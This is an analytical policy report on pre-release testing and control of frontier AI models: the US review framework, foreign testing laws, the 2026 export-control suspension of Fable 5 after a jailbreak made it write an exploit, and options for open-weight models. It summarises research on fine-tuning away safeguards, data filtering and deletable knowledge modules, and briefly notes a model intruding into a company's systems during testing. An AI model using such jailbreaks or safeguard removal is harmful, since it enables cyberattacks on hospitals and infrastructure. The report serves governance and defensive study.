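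The official was probably right about the law, since the June order did not require OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic's best models off the market. OpenAI called the preview the strongest path to broad availability within weeks, which suggests it expected a longer delay if it refused. It also said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described the result as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

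Participation was therefore voluntary in that OpenAI could have refused without breaking the order, but it still had reason to worry about the consequences of refusing. The 13 days may have been useful for security, but the government published no standard that outsiders could use to judge whether they were.

### The unpublished framework

The White House says it finalised the framework on August 1, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Three days later it presented the document to selected companies but didn't let them photograph it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so most of what the public knows comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

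According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed access logs. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and no single agency would be responsible for the review.

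Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic, since a model can gain abilities late in training, but it leaves less time to fix any problems.

Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that in September companies still didn't know how to engage the government or who would review their models. One source said officials' definition of a covered model amounted to "you know what I mean".

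Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1 and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But by early November the administration had declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government can reasonably keep its test questions secret, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on published questions, and some of the questions might help attackers. But it could publish the definition of a covered model and the qualifications for trusted partners without revealing the questions.

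The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's dual role, in which the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and government agencies would keep the final decision. Adding assessors would take time and money, but they could catch mistakes that nobody outside the classified process can see now.

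Voluntary testing has been unreliable in Britain too. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not give AISI access to test new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI has since published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but it may not have had access before the public release.

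### Testing duties in Europe, the US states and China

Companies can't opt out of the laws in the table below, though these laws differ greatly in what they require.

| Law | What it covers | Main duty at release | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model and reduce systemic risks | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2, 2025, and fines since August 2, 2026 |
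| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a report on the model | $1 million per violation | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | From January 1, 2027 |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | Since August 15, 2023 |

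The EU has the most demanding rules on dangerous capabilities. Providers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them as a malicious user might, and notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold. Those that sign the voluntary code of practice also send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before releasing it. Most of this information goes to regulators rather than the public. The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, but it can evaluate a model itself and demand that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it.

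California requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of the assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer chooses the tests and decides how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that this kind of transparency is no longer enough.

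New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban and follows California's approach.

The EU can impose much larger fines than California. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $1.5 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.002% of that company's revenue, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent there. The laws also set different training-compute thresholds, so a model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations could require testing under EU law but no public report under SB 53.

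China comes closest to requiring approval. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public assesses the service and files the results with its local internet regulator, which can run its own tests. In practice, the company waits for the regulator to accept the filing before it launches. Under official guidance from 2024, the company should have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers have to be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

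These tests mainly cover political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. A model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. China's experience shows that a government can review chatbots before launch without stopping its companies from competing. But reviewing answers to 2,000 questions is much easier than measuring what a model can do on a simulated company network.

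### The case for a power to block releases

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the US government should be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. He had earlier supported transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have burdened companies and still missed the real danger. He thinks Mythos Preview resolved this uncertainty for cyber risks, and that the same may soon happen for biological risks.

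One proposal is based on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful AI models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model if the tests showed it was unacceptably dangerous.

OpenAI published a different proposal eight days before Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A company might release a model despite the evaluator's objections, because delaying it for safety reasons could lose customers to a competitor that doesn't delay.

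Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) contains the details. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency could act if:

- the developer had not published the required reports or evaluations
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
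- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests ways to limit this power, such as requiring the agency to go to court or barring it from acting on its own view of the risk.

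Anthropic's text sets a weaker requirement than aircraft certification. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it, but the text doesn't clearly require an independent evaluation before every release. If the agency couldn't use its own judgement, it would also be unable to act on a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed. For an effective check, a government would need to require the evaluation before release and give the agency a deadline for objecting.

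### Objections to a blocking power

The most obvious drawback of testing before release is delay. OpenAI complained that the GPT-5.6 process kept its best tools from users, including cyber defenders. If open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, a 30-day review uses up 14% to 25% of that lead, and the 90 days in the May draft would have used up 43% to 75%. The loss may be smaller in practice, because defenders can use the model as trusted partners during the review, while rivals who want to distil it have to wait. A fixed deadline would stop an agency from blocking a model by failing to finish its tests.

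Smaller companies worry that large ones will shape the rules. Critics fear that the secrecy of the August framework gives some companies a head start (Nolan, 2026). According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview, and a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected Anthropic to face similar accusations of trying to lock in its dominance.

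Anthropic's financial thresholds partly address this concern, since a small start-up would have no new duties. But a small company with efficient methods might train a dangerous model without earning or spending enough to come under the rules. In 2026, large companies got a greater advantage from knowing rules that others couldn't read, and publishing the rules would remove that advantage with little downside.

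Political discretion is a more serious problem, because an administration could delay a model from a company that had criticised it and approve a friendlier competitor's. Secret criteria would make this hard to prove. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that people outside the process can't find out how the government decides. Anthropic proposes that the agency treat equally capable models alike and that developers be able to challenge its decisions quickly in court.

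A power to block releases, with published grounds and court review, could give officials less freedom than they had when making informal requests in 2026. But a new law wouldn't automatically remove their existing powers. Unless Congress also limited the use of export controls to block releases, an administration that lost in court could try again using those controls.

The tests may also be too weak to justify a ban. If the government blocked the release of models that could break into "hardened" systems, its decision on GPT-6 Astra would depend on whether it used Irregular's definition of "hardened" or OpenAI's. Tests can also miss problems, such as the technique that Amazon's researchers found soon after Fable 5's launch.

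Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. This is a good reason to start with short, renewable delays instead of permanent bans, since a mistaken delay does much less harm than a mistaken ban. It is a weaker reason to avoid compulsory testing, because evaluators improve partly by getting access to more models.

A US agency can't block a model that a foreign company releases abroad. Moonshot, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 a week after GPT-5.6's public release. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warning that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules". Blocking a model in the US might therefore keep it from Americans while attackers elsewhere use a similar one.

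Testing American models can still help in that situation, because they usually gain dangerous capabilities first. If testers found such a capability in June and the usual lag held, defenders could expect an open model with the same capability between October and January. The June order lets officials share their assessments with AI developers and researchers, but hospitals and water companies would need the warning too.

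## Export controls on chips, weights and access

The US government can already use export controls to take a model off the market overnight. Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology and information across borders. A company needs a licence to export a controlled item, and the government can refuse to grant one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses.

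BIS first applied these controls to the chips that train AI models. In 2025 it tried to extend them to model weights, and in June 2026 it restricted the use of a hosted model, for which only questions and answers cross the border.

### Chips

Since October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has limited China's access to advanced AI chips and the means of making them. It aims to keep Chinese companies from getting enough computing power to develop and run frontier models. The policy has loosened at times, as when the Trump administration approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip.

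A Chinese company can get round a ban on buying chips by renting them in another country. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American companies operating there.

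"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That many could run nearly a dozen copies of Kimi K3 on the minimum hardware Moonshot recommends. They would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, assuming they averaged 40% of their top speed. The rule therefore restricts training much more than the use of finished models.

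It is hard to tell how well chip controls have worked. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the controls failed, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over three years of tightening. They think the controls pushed China to build cheaper models and give them away. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of use among the top models in 2026.

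The OpenRouter figure is weak evidence of capability, since developers may choose a model because it is cheap. The gap might also have narrowed faster without the controls. If Chinese companies had all the computing power they wanted at home, BIS would have had little reason to write a rule about renting chips abroad. But Graylin and Rosenwasser report that, to build demand for Chinese chips, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200 even though it outperformed the domestic chips available to them.

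At the sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, halving a rival's computing power would probably set it back by less than five months, and cutting it to a tenth by about 15. Chip controls can plausibly cause delays of that length, as long as the rival doesn't make up the difference by distilling American models.

### Weights

Controls on chips don't stop someone from sending a finished model abroad. On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added model weights to the export control list for the first time. The rule also set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with caps on how many some countries could buy.

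The control on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which the official summary in the Federal Register describes as "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The rule exempted open weights, consistent with export law's general exemption for published information. It would have covered a developer copying a model file to a foreign data centre, but not a customer in Paris sending the model a question.

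Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which BIS said had "stifled American innovation". Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* notes that the administration told officials not to enforce the rule. But the entry for weights stayed in the regulations until the chip rule of November 2026 removed it.

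Even if the rule had survived, its threshold would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so the company could have sent their weights abroad without a licence.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted defenders. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks.

The government then learned that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify software flaws and write one exploit. Amazon invests heavily in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem.

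The government never published its evidence. The fullest account of its position comes from David Sacks, who had left the White House by then. In his account, as reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the order a reluctant last resort.

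The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. American citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them at short notice, so it switched off both models worldwide within hours. Its older models stayed available.

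Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

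Anthropic later based its main defence on its own comparison of models. Many weaker models, including its Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable had found. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models, could write the exploit.

Anthropic had a stake in the result, chose the models and ran the tests. But the government could easily check the claim, and officials had the report. A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable, not what a more ambitious attacker might have got with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It also says that the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

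On June 26 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter allowing certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of partners at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed offline. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but he did not explain why the model was unsafe on June 12 and acceptable on June 30.

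### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect immediately, with no public notice or comment. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that BIS sent Nvidia such letters about products bound for China as recently as 2025.

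Bloomberg published the Anthropic letter on June 16. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied on two provisions. One lets it impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That risk is credible for a model with strong hacking skills, but it doesn't explain why a user from Canada needed a licence.

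The order applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a French colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule covers a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, so whether it applies to the use of a hosted model depends largely on what the model releases when it answers a question.

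| What the government might control | Whom this would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who handle the model file, and data centres abroad | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Particular answers | Foreign users who ask for controlled technical information | The provider must classify each answer and know who is asking |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export |

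A control on weights fits export law best, because the file is itself the technology, and a control on use fits worst. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, and calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange of a prompt for an answer as a release. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power.

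Commerce's best reply is that access can in practice transfer technology, through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters by comparing distillation to recovering source code, which programmers write, from object code, the converted version that computers run. An expert can do this with considerable effort, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. Distillation is also a better argument for limiting bulk use than for stopping a foreign employee from asking a single question.

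The middle option, controlling particular answers, has more support in existing law. Export rules define technology by its content, so they cover information needed to build a controlled item whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes the Law Reform Institute's tests of models from four leading US developers. In response to ordinary questions, without jailbreaks, every model produced information in at least one category that would probably be controlled under the separate rules for weapons. The institute did not build anything from the answers to check their accuracy.

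A rule restricting particular answers would be very hard to follow, because deciding whether a technical document is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the reader's nationality and location. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada but be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Commerce's letter, however, restricted the two models as a whole and did not identify any particular answers. Judging by the published arguments, the part of the order with the largest effect had the weakest legal basis.

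### The lawsuit

No court has decided the question. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order went beyond what the export control statute and other laws allow. Legion also argued that the models were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some sanctions.

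Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another company, and the recipient would know no more than Anthropic did about whether the letter was legal. An order that lasts 18 days is hard to challenge, because it is likely to end before a judge rules.

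Critics also suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic. The two were already disputing military use of Claude, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* described the June order as the mandatory preclearance that the president's executive order had disclaimed ten days earlier, and criticised its application to a disfavoured firm without published criteria.

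Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that in August a judge found the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights by blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk. That ruling concerned a different decision by a different department. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which suggests that its worry about cyber capabilities was at least partly genuine, although it gave OpenAI a request rather than an order.

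### Effects on rivals and foreign customers

Competitors used the shutdown to advertise. On June 13, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights and promised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three as responses to the order. The order can't have caused anyone to build GLM-5.2, because training a model of that size takes far longer than a day. At most, it affected when Z.ai released the model and how the company sold it.

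The effect on foreign governments may be larger but will take longer to appear. A foreign hospital system or ministry that builds its software on an American model now knows that the US government can cut off access with little warning. The sensible precaution is to keep a second supplier or a downloaded model in reserve. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers in a post to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate".

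Some of the evidence for a turn away from American AI predates the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that build on Qwen, but both countries chose Qwen in 2025. There is also little sign that ordinary users left, since ChatGPT and Gemini both kept growing into the autumn. Government contracts that changed supplier after June would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have collected it.

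The order also threatened the developer's own work. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories at up to 70%, and say such a ban would lock most engineers out of their own models. That probably overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover. But Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign staff might remove some of the people needed to fix the problem.

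### Whether the order prevented any misuse

There is no public evidence that the order stopped an attack. Fable had been available for three days before the order, and anyone who wanted to repeat what Amazon's researchers did could have used an older model throughout the shutdown. If Anthropic's comparison is right, blocking this technique prevented almost no misuse.

The shutdown may have prevented something the public doesn't know about, such as an attempt to extend the jailbreak to more dangerous tasks. It also pressured Anthropic to fix the weakness quickly. Anthropic could have trained its new classifier while the model stayed online, but according to Sacks, it had declined to act when asked.

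Including Mythos 5 is harder to justify. Its users were vetted organisations that already had looser safeguards, so a way round Fable's safeguards gave them nothing new. Taking Mythos away left them for two weeks without their best tool for finding flaws.

### The case for an emergency power

A government may need this power even if it used the power badly in June. Suppose someone posts a universal jailbreak for a hosted model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra. Thousands of people could be using the jailbreak before a court or legislature met. The provider could shut the model down itself, but it would lose revenue and perhaps customers, and it might believe the danger was small.

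A wrongful suspension of a few days does limited, mostly reversible damage, but nobody can undo a wave of break-ins at hospitals. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out an export lawyer's argument for stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose such controls but concede that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages against financial systems and infrastructure if its guardrails failed.

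In a hypothetical case where a suspension costs $500 million and a genuine universal jailbreak would cause $20 billion in damage, suspending the model is worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is genuine exceeds 2.5%. If attackers could do 90% of the same damage with other models, the suspension would prevent only $2 billion of it, and the chance would have to exceed 25%. Officials should therefore run a comparison like Anthropic's before suspending a model. For the tasks in the Amazon report, that comparison would have taken hours rather than weeks.

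Export control law is a poor basis for this power, mainly because it restricts access by nationality. The June order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while barring a French hospital's security team. A dedicated law could allow an agency to suspend a model, or only its cyber functions, for everyone. The suspension could expire after a few days unless the agency showed its evidence to a judge, in private if necessary. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the standards.

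In July, members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after the Hugging Face break-in (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)). BIS could also improve matters without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests it publish the technical thresholds that concern it, using a temporary category on the control list, so that developers know in advance which models might need a licence.

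Neither change would help with open weights such as GLM-5.2, which no letter from the Commerce Department could have switched off.

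## Rules for open-weight models

A government can press the provider of a hosted model to change it for as long as the service runs. With an open-weight model, it has to act before the developer publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues call these releases one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterwards.

Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, and nobody can monitor what they do with it on their own machines. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss weights in August 2025, its researchers trained a version that almost never refused unsafe requests and was about as capable as the original, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

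None of this matters much for a model that can't do serious harm. Tse and colleagues therefore limit their framework to open models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of frontier models, so that it doesn't burden other developers who publish weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If users can remove a model's refusals, a developer could instead try to build a model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

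The filter was meant to keep the models from learning facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what someone would need for a biological weapon. It searched every training document for a list of suspicious terms. The strictest version removed every document with at least two of those terms, about 8% of the total. A milder version had a small classifier check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

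The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two biology tests, but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing knowledge, the models remained resistant after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier protections had failed within a few hundred steps.

That is a big improvement, but 10,000 steps took only 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing time. The dataset they used was deliberately mild, yet it cost its makers more than $200,000, including the test questions. A state could probably assemble a more dangerous dataset, but a lone novice would struggle to do so.

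A more basic weakness of the method is that a model that doesn't know a fact can still use it when a document supplies it. The filtered models did well on questions that came with the relevant passage. A second protection, which disrupts how the model processes harmful text, reduced this problem, but no combination of protections worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model. This is only partly reassuring, since a novice may need help understanding the paper.

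Filtering training data seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so it suits biology better than hacking. It doesn't reliably stop a model from producing toxic text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that developers of specialised biology models already filter their data. For example, the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

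### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI used a milder approach for gpt-oss. It filtered out some hazardous biology text and cut several other biology datasets roughly in half. On biology tests, gpt-oss still did about as well as OpenAI's o4-mini, a model of similar general capability whose training data had not been cut in the same way. Halving the data therefore seems to have achieved little. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model trained on 5,000 papers on a subject instead of 10,000 can still learn most of it.

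The study mainly aimed to find out how capable a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss at biology or hacking by fine-tuning it. OpenAI assumed the attacker had expert data and at least $1 million for computing, but lacked the means to train a similar model from scratch.

The altered model scored below OpenAI's closed o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and led by one point on the other. On tests by the outside organisation SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and beat DeepSeek R1 by three to five points. The extra training barely improved its hacking, and it failed on every simulated network unless the testers gave it hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in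 creating a known threat.

These results are now 16 months old and are a poor guide to the open models of late 2026. The method is still useful because it tests the model an attacker would have, rather than the version with safeguards that the developer releases. The study also warns that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, and expects that even small open models may reach "High" if progress continues.

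### Modules that a developer can delete

An ordinary model mixes what it learns about viruses with everything else it learns, which makes that knowledge hard to remove later. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small block of extra weights for each sensitive subject. The virology block always learns from training text about virology, while the shared weights learn from it only part of the time. The developer can delete the block after training.

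The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The researchers compared five versions, one with no blocks and four with a single block each. The modular method produced all five from one training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each. Blocks also work in combination, so four of them allow 16 versions of one model.

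A company could publish the weights of a version of its model that lacks virology knowledge, and offer the full version to vetted biologists as a hosted service. This would let open-weight developers provide something like trusted access.

Developers can't label every document correctly, so the researchers also tried labelling only half the training text. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match its skill at predicting text on the forbidden subject. Filtering produced a score of 0.85, because it missed the unlabelled documents, and the modular method produced 0.60. A score of 0.60 still reflects substantial skill, though some of it comes from general language ability. The gap between forbidden and permitted subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

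The result may not hold for a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 560 times as many weights as the largest model in the study. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted knowledge with only about half a million tokens, while *Deep Ignorance* used 600 times as many. They don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, or how well it works when dangerous and useful skills overlap. Their cybersecurity text consisted of academic papers, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could remove hacking skill and leave programming intact.

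A government could reasonably encourage these methods for biology, but none of them yet justifies letting a developer publish a dangerous model on the grounds that it has deleted the dangerous part.

### Six options

| Option | Who has to act | What it does about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Watch and prepare | Government testers | Nothing until the government uses its findings |
| Tests before publication | Developers within reach of the law | Can stop a dangerous release |
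| Duties on hosting sites and clouds | Companies that distribute or run models | Makes weights harder to find and run |
| Procurement bans | Government departments and contractors | Almost nothing |
| Sanctions on developers | Suppliers, banks and customers | Might discourage later releases |
| General ban | Everyone | Mostly stops people who obey it |

In 2024, the US Commerce Department's NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models. The government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if models crossed them, possibly by restricting access to weights. This approach requires skilled testers, early access to the leading closed models, and a legal power already in place. By December 2026 the United States had testers but had published no threshold. It is also unclear which legal power an agency would use, since export law generally exempts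 published information.

**Testing.** The federal review framework of August 2026 leaves out open models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls this a mistake and cites Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got into an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that this is no reason to test it less strictly.

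Tests of an open-weight model should measure what it can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did. This answers the common objection that tests are pointless if users can strip out the safeguards. MacCarthy's reply, that closed models can lose their safeguards too, is weaker. A thorough test may cost more than a start-up can afford, so a government would have to exempt weaker models or pay for some of the testing itself.

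**Hosting duties.** A law could make platforms such as Hugging Face remove models that fail a test and forbid cloud companies from running them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes heavier restrictions, also argues that firms providing access are often best placed to act. The chips needed to run K3 cost at least $450,000, so most attackers would have to rent them. A cloud company could recognise an exact copy of a banned file, but a user can alter the weights, and foreign clouds may not cooperate. The duty would also become less effective as smaller models with the same abilities became able to run on home computers.

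A government can easily enforce a ban on its own use of an open-weight model. Such a ban may protect official data, but it doesn't stop attackers from using the model.

**Sanctions.** After Moonshot released K3, the Trump administration considered putting the company on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to listed companies without a licence. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, but that didn't stop the company from publishing GLM-5.2. Broader financial sanctions could hurt more, but they would punish a developer after its model's weights had already spread widely.

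### Whether anyone could enforce a ban

*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. A ban on publishing would be fairly easy to enforce against a large American developer, which has offices, assets and lawyers. A ban on possession would be much harder to enforce, because K3's file takes about three hours to copy over a gigabit connection and thousands of people could have it before an agency finished drafting an order.

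MacCarthy compares outlawing a dangerous model to gun control, which some criminals evade but which still saves lives. In this view, a ban would drive the model underground, where ordinary companies wouldn't go and attackers would have more trouble finding it. That is plausible for casual offenders, but the dark-web trade in custom models for making child abuse images shows that an underground market can serve committed ones. Those models are much smaller than K3, which would be harder to share and run in secret.

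Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would be the least useful version, because the businesses that complied would not have been the attackers.

Khawam (2026) takes a middle position in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that export controls can still work if they apply at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious chokepoint, since a company without enough of them can't train a frontier model to release. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule on renting chips abroad, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), targets this chokepoint. It can delay future models like K3 but doesn't affect K3 itself.

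### Free speech

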